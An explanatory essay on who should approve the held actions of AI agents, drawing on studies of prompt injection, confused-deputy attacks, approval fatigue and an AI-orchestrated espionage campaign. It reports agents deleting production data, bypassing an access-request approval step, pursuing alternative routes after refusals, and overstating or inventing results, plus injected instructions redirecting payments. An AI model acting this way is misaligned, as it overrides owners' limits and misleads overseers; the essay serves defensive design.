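# Who should approve the held actions of AI agents: end users, operators or security reviewers

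## What a held action is and who could approve it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Many agents pause before consequential actions, such as payments or deletions. A held action is one that the agent has proposed and the system has paused until an approver, either a person or a program, allows or refuses it. Software companies now offer ready-made software for pausing actions, but mostly leave customers to choose the approver. The choice matters because the person who knows what was requested, the person with the authority to permit the action and the person able to judge its safety may be different people.

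### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent changes things in other systems, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus as examples. Such agents run commands on a computer, alter software and browse the web for a user. Each action involves several parties. The end user gives the agent its task and is usually also the requester, meaning the person whose instruction led the agent to propose the action. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the user and operator as separate sources of authority, since a user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids.

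An agent acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description of the inputs it takes. The model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in the inputs. Software around the model then executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. For example, an employee might ask an agent in a company's accounts department to pay 48,000 euros to a new supplier. The agent reads the invoice, finds the bank details and writes a call to the payment tool with the payee, account number, amount and date. The call is only a proposal at this point, so no money has moved and the software can still stop the payment.

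Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model separates instructions from data, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. The supplier's invoice could also contain a hidden line telling the agent to use a different account number.

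Models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests on 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a step the user's task required. The cheaper models, the kind companies use for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%. One flagship never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models always did. These were attempts in a sandbox on one independent researcher's benchmark, so they don't measure how often theft would succeed, but they do explain why operators hold payments.

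### The steps of a hold

A hold begins when software outside the model intercepts the proposed call. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a design for agents that run on a user's own machine. An interceptor receives each call before it can run, a policy engine classifies it as allowed, denied or in need of approval, and an approval engine sends the calls that need approval to the user. In the accounts department, the operator might have written a rule that holds the company's first payment to any payee, which would apply to the 48,000 euro call.

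The system then stores the call and pauses that task. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system with 85 tools that saves a snapshot of the tool's name, its inputs, the records it refers to and the risk assessment. The agent can carry on with other tasks in the meantime. Storing the exact call matters because an agent builds an action in stages, from a plain-language request to a plan to final values. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, point out that an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. If a finance manager approves "pay the new supplier" before the agent fills in the account number, nobody has checked the number the bank uses.

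Next, a request goes to an approver. In Pan and Hou's system, each tool has a policy that specifies who may answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, recommends that a separate reviewer see the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes three outcomes for the request. The run continues if the request is approved, stops if it is rejected, and either stops or stays on hold if it times out, depending on the organisation's settings. After an approval, Pan and Hou's system reloads the snapshot and resumes where it stopped, so the inputs cannot change in the meantime. After a refusal, it returns the approver's reasons, which the agent can pass to the user.

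An approval should also work only once. If the approval for the new supplier worked twice, the supplier would receive 96,000 euros instead of 48,000. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work for a security company, tested this limit by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 trials. They ran the test on a small reference program that keeps its records in memory, so it is weak evidence of how a live payment system would behave.

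Time limits on approval requests can change who makes the decision. In the sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation for the company's agent platform, expense claims wait up to seven days for an answer. The code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the claim to a manager after 24, which replaces one approver with another. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed" if review times out, which means treating silence as a refusal.

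### Which actions, who decides, and what the log keeps

Anyone who builds an approval system has to decide which actions to hold, who approves or rejects each one, and how to record the decision. People often group these questions under "human in the loop", and a good answer to one can make it easy to miss that another is unanswered.

Most published detail concerns which actions to hold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let others through, and the rest go to a human. Actions are sorted by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. Pan and Hou give each tool a base risk score from 0 to 3. Conditions such as having no undo path add a level, narrower scope subtracts one, and a final score of 2 or more triggers a hold. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system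 for scientific computing, agents edit files freely in the user's workflow and data directories but ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, partly because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions.

How an approval is recorded is a separate matter. In *AgenticOS*, a proposal for an operating system built around agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want the log to show the result, who confirmed it, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes the problem with lacking such a record in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. If an agent works through a shared administrator account, the log shows that account, and an investigator cannot tell who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it.

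*A Two-Dimensional Framework* sends its remaining cases to "the human" for a decision but does not specify which human. OpenAI's guide allows "a person or policy" to decide, and its sample program approves every held call in a loop. Cloudflare's sample has one field for the person who requested an expense and another for the person who approved it, but the approval function never compares the two, so an employee could approve their own claim. These are teaching examples, and their publishers presumably expect developers to add the missing check, but the code runs without it.

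### The candidates

The end user is the obvious person to ask. In *PegasusAI Studio*, the scientist who set the task also approves or rejects the held actions. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 include approval at the moment of action. For the 48,000 euro payment, the end user is the employee who requested it.

The operator can decide instead, through a person responsible for what the action affects. A manager might approve spending from a department's budget, and a system's owner might approve changes to that system. *A Unified Policy Architecture* argues for this on the grounds that approval separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. At the company in the example, the finance manager would be the natural choice.

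A security reviewer is someone the operator assigns to judge the risk of held actions, and who did not request those actions. To check the payment, a reviewer might look up the supplier in the company register and call it on a number that did not come from the invoice.

An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that approves or refuses held actions. Some use a second language model to judge whether the proposed call fits the user's request. Others only compare values. ScopeGate, for example, built by Mellafe Zuvic, checks that the operator has listed the tool, that the account is on a list of verified accounts, that the amount is below a ceiling, and that the call carries a key that prevents accidental repeats. It denies any call that fails a check and uses no language model.

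An operator can write rules that send different kinds of request to different approvers, rather than choosing one approver for all of them. To write these rules well, the operator has to know what it wants each approver to judge.

### Intent, authority and safety

One click on an approval button can express three judgements: that the action is what the person asked for (intent), that they are entitled to permit it (authority), and that it will not cause unacceptable harm (safety).

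Researchers have repeatedly found cases where some of these hold and others do not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agent permissions, concludes that tools should distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent that an attacker has manipulated: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The payment to the new supplier can fail any one of the three while meeting the other two.

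Suppose the employee asked for the payment to go out at the end of the month, and the agent has dated it today. The supplier is genuine, the company owes the money, and the employee may release payments of this size. Paying early costs the company almost nothing. The action therefore passes the tests of authority and safety, but it fails the test of intent because the employee asked for a later date.

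Now suppose the date is right and the employee wants exactly this payment, but company rules let staff at that grade release no more than 10,000 euros. The debt is real and paying it would harm nobody, so the only problem is that the employee lacks the authority to approve the payment.

In the last case, the employee wants the payment and has a limit of 50,000 euros, but the supplier is a front that a fraudster registered last month. Intent and authority are both in order, but if the payment goes through, the company will lose 48,000 euros because no goods will arrive.

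The employee could catch the wrong date by reading the screen, but could not raise the spending limit or tell the fraudster's invoice from any other by looking at it.

The line between intent and safety is sometimes unclear. If planted text has changed the account number, the employee can truthfully say "yes, I asked to pay this supplier" even though the stored call would pay someone else. An approver who judges intent therefore has to check the call itself, including the account number, rather than a friendly summary of it. Software has a related limit. The system that Wu and colleagues specify checks the final action against a structured record of the request, but they state that a match does not prove the record captured what the person wanted.

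The candidates are in different positions to make each judgement:

| Approver | Intent | Authority | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Yes, first-hand | Only within their own limits | Partly: familiar with the work, less often with fraud |
| Operator, through a manager or system owner | Only by asking the requester | Yes, for their own budget or system | Partly: can weigh the business consequences |
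| Security reviewer | Only by asking the requester | Can check the rules, but seldom controls the budget | Yes, with enough evidence and time |
| Automated reviewer | Only by inference from the recorded request | Can apply limits that the operator has written down | Only risks that its rules or training cover |

Wang and colleagues argue that intent can originate only with the human who has it, so everyone below the table's first row has to ask or guess. The table shows what each approver is in a position to judge, not how well they judge it. An end user who is well placed to judge intent may still approve a request without reading it, and so may a security reviewer with forty requests waiting.

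### Why a valid login does not settle authority

A system can't establish authority just by verifying who is asking, even though authority looks like the easiest of the three judgements to automate. An employee can sign in with a password and a second factor, and the request can still be improper. Security engineers have known this for decades as the confused deputy problem.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was in a system directory. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler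 had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

Every check had passed. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it as well as its own, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Tymshare's engineers added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, a user who knew the billing file's name could not redirect output there without also giving the compiler a capability for that file.

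An agent with its own credentials is in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using a set *R* of permitted (party, resource) pairs. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent acts for a user on a resource and *R* contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). In the paper's example, an employee who has signed in properly but has no right to the personnel database asks to see everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it fetches the figures. The payment works the same way. The company's bank accepts the agent's credential for 48,000 euros, and the employee's limit of 10,000 exists only in a company rule that the bank has never seen.

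*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that this pattern is not unique to AI and can bypass many kinds of process. Language models are especially exposed to it, however, because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction. Prompt injection lets people with no login exploit the same weakness. Surapani and colleagues analyse it as a variant in which the model treats outside text as if it had the human user's authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and adds that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and the damage with a language model.

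Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools (payment tools, in Stripe's case). All of them let a developer limit which tools an agent can reach, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is permitted. In a demonstration with a mock merchant system, a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account ran under LangChain's normal settings, but ScopeGate denied the identical call.

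An agent can also try to bypass approval when no attacker is involved. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant access directly. In the design Vuppala recommends, the employee logs in to establish who is asking and confirms what they want to submit. Access still requires a decision by the designated approver, and the system checks again that the approver has authority over that dashboard before acting on it. Vuppala also insists on proof that a human gave the confirmation, such as a tap on a passkey for riskier requests, because the record is worthless if the agent can press its own approve button.

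A badly placed approval step can recreate Hardy's problem. If the system accepts the employee's click as enough to release the 48,000 euros, the agent's credential is used to make a payment the employee wanted, without anyone entitled to spend that sum taking part. A list of verified accounts helps with suppliers the company already pays, but it cannot include a new one, so ScopeGate would refuse this payment outright. Mellafe Zuvic requires that entries on the list come from the operator and never from a model's output, so someone at the company still has to decide whether to add this supplier.

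## The case for asking the end user

Most agent products send a held action to the person who gave the agent its task. The argument for this arrangement has three premises:

1. Only the user knows what they meant the agent to do.
2. The agent acts with the user's authority, and the user bears the result.
3. The user is present and can answer at once.

On this argument, the user should approve or refuse the action. For the 48,000 euro payment, that is the employee who requested it. The premises cover what the user wants, what the user may permit and whether the user is available, but not whether the user can recognise a harmful action. Many of the problems with user approval arise when the user cannot.

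### Only the user knows what was meant

Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for the first premise. They point out that people give loose instructions. "Fix this bug" doesn't say which files the agent may change, and a person who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions unintentionally authorises whatever an attacker put there. A second model that checks each action against such an instruction has only a poor record of what the person meant to allow. The instruction may also leave out facts such as how much risk the person will accept. Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fix this, because no model can work out a fact that nobody gave it.

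They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent's model may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. A direct statement from the user, such as a rule that the agent may read only one folder, leaves much less to infer. Their last reason is commercial practice. Of the 21 systems, 15 had approval at the moment of action, 16 let people set boundaries on what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. None used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent.

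Commercial practice is the weakest of these reasons. Companies might ask users because the feature is cheap to build, or because it leaves the customer responsible for the outcome. The count also dates from April 2026, and practice has changed since then. Wang and colleagues cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as one of the systems that rely on people. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of the company's plans would use a classifier in place of most approval requests. The classifier checks, among other things, whether an action fits what the user asked for.

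The argument from missing information is stronger, but it supports asking users what they want, which is narrower than asking them to approve actions. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on software tasks by up to 74%. Those agents asked what the person wanted, whereas an approval request usually concerns a command the agent has already chosen. The accounts employee's knowledge is much more useful for answering "Should this go out today or at the end of the month?" than "Allow this call to the payment tool?"

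A user can also know what they meant and still not know what an action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Their paper, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gives the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program. One of the project's outside packages is malicious, and its build script reads the developer's SSH key, which can unlock other computers, and changes the developer's command-line settings. The developer wanted to compile the program, and the request shows only the command, so an honest and attentive user would approve it.

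The agent often can't warn them either. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People chose to publish these reports, so the collection doesn't measure how often agents cause damage, but it does show that the person who knows the task best may lack the facts needed to judge a command.

### Whose authority and whose loss

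The second premise holds up well on a personal computer. A coding agent runs with the user's own privileges. The reports include agents wiping a home directory and personal documents, and in such cases the user loses the files. Of the harms whose recoverability Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40% were at least partly permanent. It's hard to see why anyone else should decide what happens to the only copy of a user's documents.

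At work, agents often act on things that belong to the employer or are shared with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are copies of code kept on a server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. In another example, adapted from the log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. If the user had approved that deletion, a colleague might have lost a day's work without the user losing anything.

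The losses can be much larger than one person's work. In another case at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues trace to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work. A live database usually serves people who had no say in what the developer allowed the agent to do.

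Anthropic also examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model scored the severity of each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. The rate among all sessions is probably much lower, since these had already been flagged, but users were the approvers in sessions where the damage reached production systems.

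The payment to the new supplier has the same structure. If the supplier is a front, the employee may face awkward questions, but the company loses its 48,000 euros. The employee also has a reason to say yes, because approving the payment finishes the task right away. Users therefore have a strong claim to decide about their own files and money, but at work they can decide only within the limits their employer has set. An employer has good reason to set those limits below any sum it could not comfortably lose.

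### What developers do with a request

The third premise is about people's behaviour, so researchers can test it. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents reported fully understanding their agents, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents did what they claimed to be doing. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and several said they understood only what they could see, such as the finished code. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

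Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Many looked for one detail, such as the name of the file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). These habits save time, but an approver can miss what needs checking. For example, an accounts employee who looks only at the supplier's name would miss a changed account number.

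Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable granting read-only access. Most were also more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%), when the access had clear bounds (81.3%), or when they trusted the tool or its maker (57.0%). However, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of a computer (56.1%).

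These are sensible rules of thumb, and the attention to task fit supports the first premise, because the user is well placed to notice a request unrelated to the job. The near-universal comfort with read-only access is less sensible, because a leak starts with reading, and a developer can't take back a leaked password the way they can restore a deleted file from a backup. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified.

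Users' attention also varies with time and deadlines. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that approving a request every ten seconds defeated the agent's purpose of saving time. Users may well be present and able to answer at once, but when they do, they often haven't thought about the answer.

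All of this comes from what volunteers said about themselves, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The survey also covers developers, who probably understand commands better than an accounts employee does.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. Anthropic's usage figures are the most widely cited evidence for it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%.

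A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests should be approved. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them, and someone who never read any would approve 100%. A rate of 97% could come from careful users who also refuse some harmless requests, or from careless users who occasionally refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. The approval rate alone doesn't measure how users responded to the harmful requests.

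Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but 3% of individual permission requests. So the same product can get users to push back. This supports asking end users only a little, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a developer may reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach.

A better test is to show people a harmful request and record what they do. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

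Those testers worked in someone else's test environment, so developers might do better when their own systems are at stake. Anthropic also published the results to support its automated reviewer. The drop over a session fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may also reach more requests in a session, which would explain part of the drop. But 86% of testers missed a clearly dangerous command, so users could be several times more careful in real work and still miss many.

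Some users turn off approval requests entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises as users gain experience.

### An experiment with people outside software

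Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 United States residents who worked outside the software industry and so had more in common with the accounts employee than with a developer. Each supervised a simulated agent through one day, with an inbox to sort in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and travel plans to finish in the evening.

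The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling. No attacker was involved, and the agent presented each action in plain language.

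Yan compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

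| Outcome | User decides every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

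People who decided every action did better than Anthropic's testers. They refused 142 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task. Almost a third of the requests they approved were to call the airport and confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, their approval rate for overreach falls to about 32%. They also completed 94.1% of the required actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

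After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

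Yan can't say why this group approved so many of the requests it received. Part of the difference could come from who was asked, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. This can't explain all of it, because the group also blocked less overreach in total.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but approving such an action isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who accepts an offer of travel insurance has arguably just extended the task, as they are entitled to do with their own money. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle similar actions. In the rules group, they approved 24 of 56 requests for actions that they had said, about 10 minutes earlier, the agent should never take. They may have reconsidered, or the request may have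 worn down a preference they still held, so a click may not show what someone really wants.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked the least. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an approval system works.

The experiment was a simulation with no real money, and participants took about 11 minutes, which is too short to measure the fatigue of a working week. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group, but it already showed a 25-point gap between them and the people who decided every action, so the later recruits did not create the effect.

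### Better requests, and fewer of them

Wang and colleagues accept that user approval currently works badly. They say a single instruction to reorganise a login system can trigger dozens of approval requests, turning developers into "OK-button machines". They propose making the requests better and fewer, because removing the user would also remove the only direct source of information about what the user intends.

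Some evidence supports making approval requests more informative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

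The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact values in the call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but stated the combined effect in one sentence, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

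Participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with the simplest screen, 43.3% with the exact values, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the combined statement. Most of the drop in approvals came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the combined statement works better than the log, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero.

The improvement came with slower decisions, at a median of 33.2 seconds with the combined statement against 16.3 with the simplest screen, and people found the work considerably more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. Participants still let through about one harmful request in four, even though half the requests were harmful, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one bad request in several hundred would probably do worse.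 Hossain and colleagues also supplied correct statements for the study, whereas a working system has to find the hidden connection itself. Their monitoring software detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test.

If good requests take twice as long to answer, people can handle fewer of them. Wang and colleagues favour asking only about risky actions, and cite RTBAS, a research system that blocked every targeted attack in controlled tests while reducing usefulness by 2%. But fewer requests don't necessarily produce more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, seven of which were overreach. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, no better than the people who had to answer all 18. A longer study might find a benefit, since fatigue would have time to build up.

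Yan also proposes reducing the number of requests by having the system learn from past answers. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the system could suggest a rule that allows them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline, and that a system that treats it as a preference would turn careless clicks into permanent permissions. Yan would have the user confirm the new rule, but this helps only if they read that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

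The way users refuse actions also needs work. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. The paper recommends letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. An employee who refuses a payment to one account could then also tell the agent not to look for another way to pay the supplier.

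YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the user judge results instead of commands. It keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate with fewer interruptions. Reviewing results addresses the problem of commands whose effects nobody can see, but it relies on being able to undo those effects. A company may not be able to take back a bank transfer once the money has left, and nobody can take back a message that someone has read.

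If the accounts department adopts every improvement that applies to a payment, an employee who reads the whole request will probably catch an account number that differs from the one on a genuine invoice. They still can't exceed their spending limit or recognise a fraudulent invoice from the screen. If the employee wants the payment to go through, because they are part of the fraud or because a fraudster has convinced them that the supplier is real, a clearer request will only make it easier for them to approve it.

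## When the user is the source of the attack

User approval protects a company only if users would refuse an agent's harmful actions, and some wouldn't. An employee may be stealing from the company, a thief may be using an employee's account, or an honest employee may believe a fraudster's story. The company's log may show the same valid login, clear request and quick approval in all three cases, but each needs a different defence.

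### Four cases to keep apart

A malicious user is who they claim to be and intends the harm. This could be a dishonest employee, or a customer who abuses a company's agent to get something the company would not agree to give them.

An impostor is someone else acting as the user. They may have stolen the user's account, or the agent may have mistaken a stranger for its owner.

A deceived user is honest and properly logged in, but a fraudster has persuaded them to ask for a harmful action and approve it.

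In a prompt injection attack, the user is honest and wants something reasonable, but planted text has misled the agent into proposing an action the user didn't ask for. Malicious users, impostors and deceived users all want the held action to run as it stands, but a user whose agent has been misled doesn't, and so has a reason to refuse after reading the request.

The payment of 48,000 euros to the new supplier can go wrong in all four ways:

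| Case | What happens | Does user approval stop it? | Do stronger identity checks stop it? | Who could still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The employee secretly owns the supplier and made up the invoice | No, the employee wants the money to go out | No, but they help prove who approved it | A finance manager or security reviewer who investigates the supplier |
| Impostor | A thief requests the payment from the employee's account | No, if the approval request reaches the thief | Often, if the thief lacks the employee's device | The real employee, or a reviewer who phones them |
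| Deceived user | A fraudster convinces the employee that a sham supplier is real | Rarely, because the employee believes the story | No, the employee is genuine | A reviewer who checks the story elsewhere, or a bank with the power to delay the payment |
| Honest user, misled agent | Hidden text in a real supplier's invoice makes the agent use another account | Yes, if the employee notices the account number | No, the employee is genuine | The employee, or anyone who checks the number against a trusted record |

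### Malicious users

Suppose the employee registered the supplier last month, wrote the invoice and told the agent to pay it. The approval request is accurate in every detail, and the employee approves it to steal the money. A stronger login only confirms the employee's identity. That gives the company good evidence afterwards, which may deter some people, but it doesn't stop the payment.

Spending limits help a little. If the employee can release payments only up to 10,000 euros, someone else has to approve a payment of 48,000. But an employee who knows the limit can split that amount into five invoices of 9,600 euros each. To stop the theft, someone has to investigate the supplier without relying on the employee's answers.

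Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much larger case in which the users were the attackers. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

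Much of the people's work was giving approval. They picked the targets, then decided when the agent should go from surveying a target to breaking in, whether it could use stolen login details to get further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, the agent worked on a database for two to six hours, and then a person reviewed its work for five to twenty minutes and decided what to steal.

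A request for the user's approval would have gone to the attackers, who would have said yes. They already made the decisions at the most consequential points, with a written summary of the findings to read first, which is the kind of oversight that many approval systems aim for. Their reviews probably improved the attack, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, and the attackers had to check its claims before relying on them.

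The attackers had also built the software around the agent, so they could have deleted any rule that sent break-ins to an independent reviewer. A company's approval rules bind its employees only because the employees can't change them. The accounts department can therefore rely on independent review, which the victims of GTG-1002 couldn't do.

Anthropic, which provided the model, could still intervene because the attackers didn't control its servers. The sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded. An outside reviewer would have needed to see more than one request at a time, since Anthropic found that individual tasks looked legitimate. All of this comes from the company's own account of how people misused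 its product, which can't show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed, there or at other providers.

Companies face a related problem when they let the public use their agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that a customer service agent serves many people with conflicting aims, so no single customer's wishes can determine what it may do. Otherwise a customer could use the agent to carry out malicious actions. They cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. Asking the user to confirm before handing over an account would not stop such an attack, because the hacker would approve the request.

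That example fits two of the cases, because someone who takes over another person's account is also an impostor. The distinction matters when a company chooses a defence, because requiring proof of account ownership would prevent the takeover but would not stop a genuine customer from claiming a refund for goods that arrived safely.

### Impostors

Suppose a thief has the accounts employee's login and tells the agent to pay the new supplier. The agent holds the payment, but the approval request appears in the same chat window, and the thief approves it. The approval step here records the thief's decision a second time but doesn't protect the company. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that double-checked before a destructive step and received confirmation from someone who was not its owner.

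Account theft is common enough to plan for. Organisations filed over 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, more than in the first half of any previous year. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. The total covers all types of fraud, and the number of cases that involved an AI agent is unknown.

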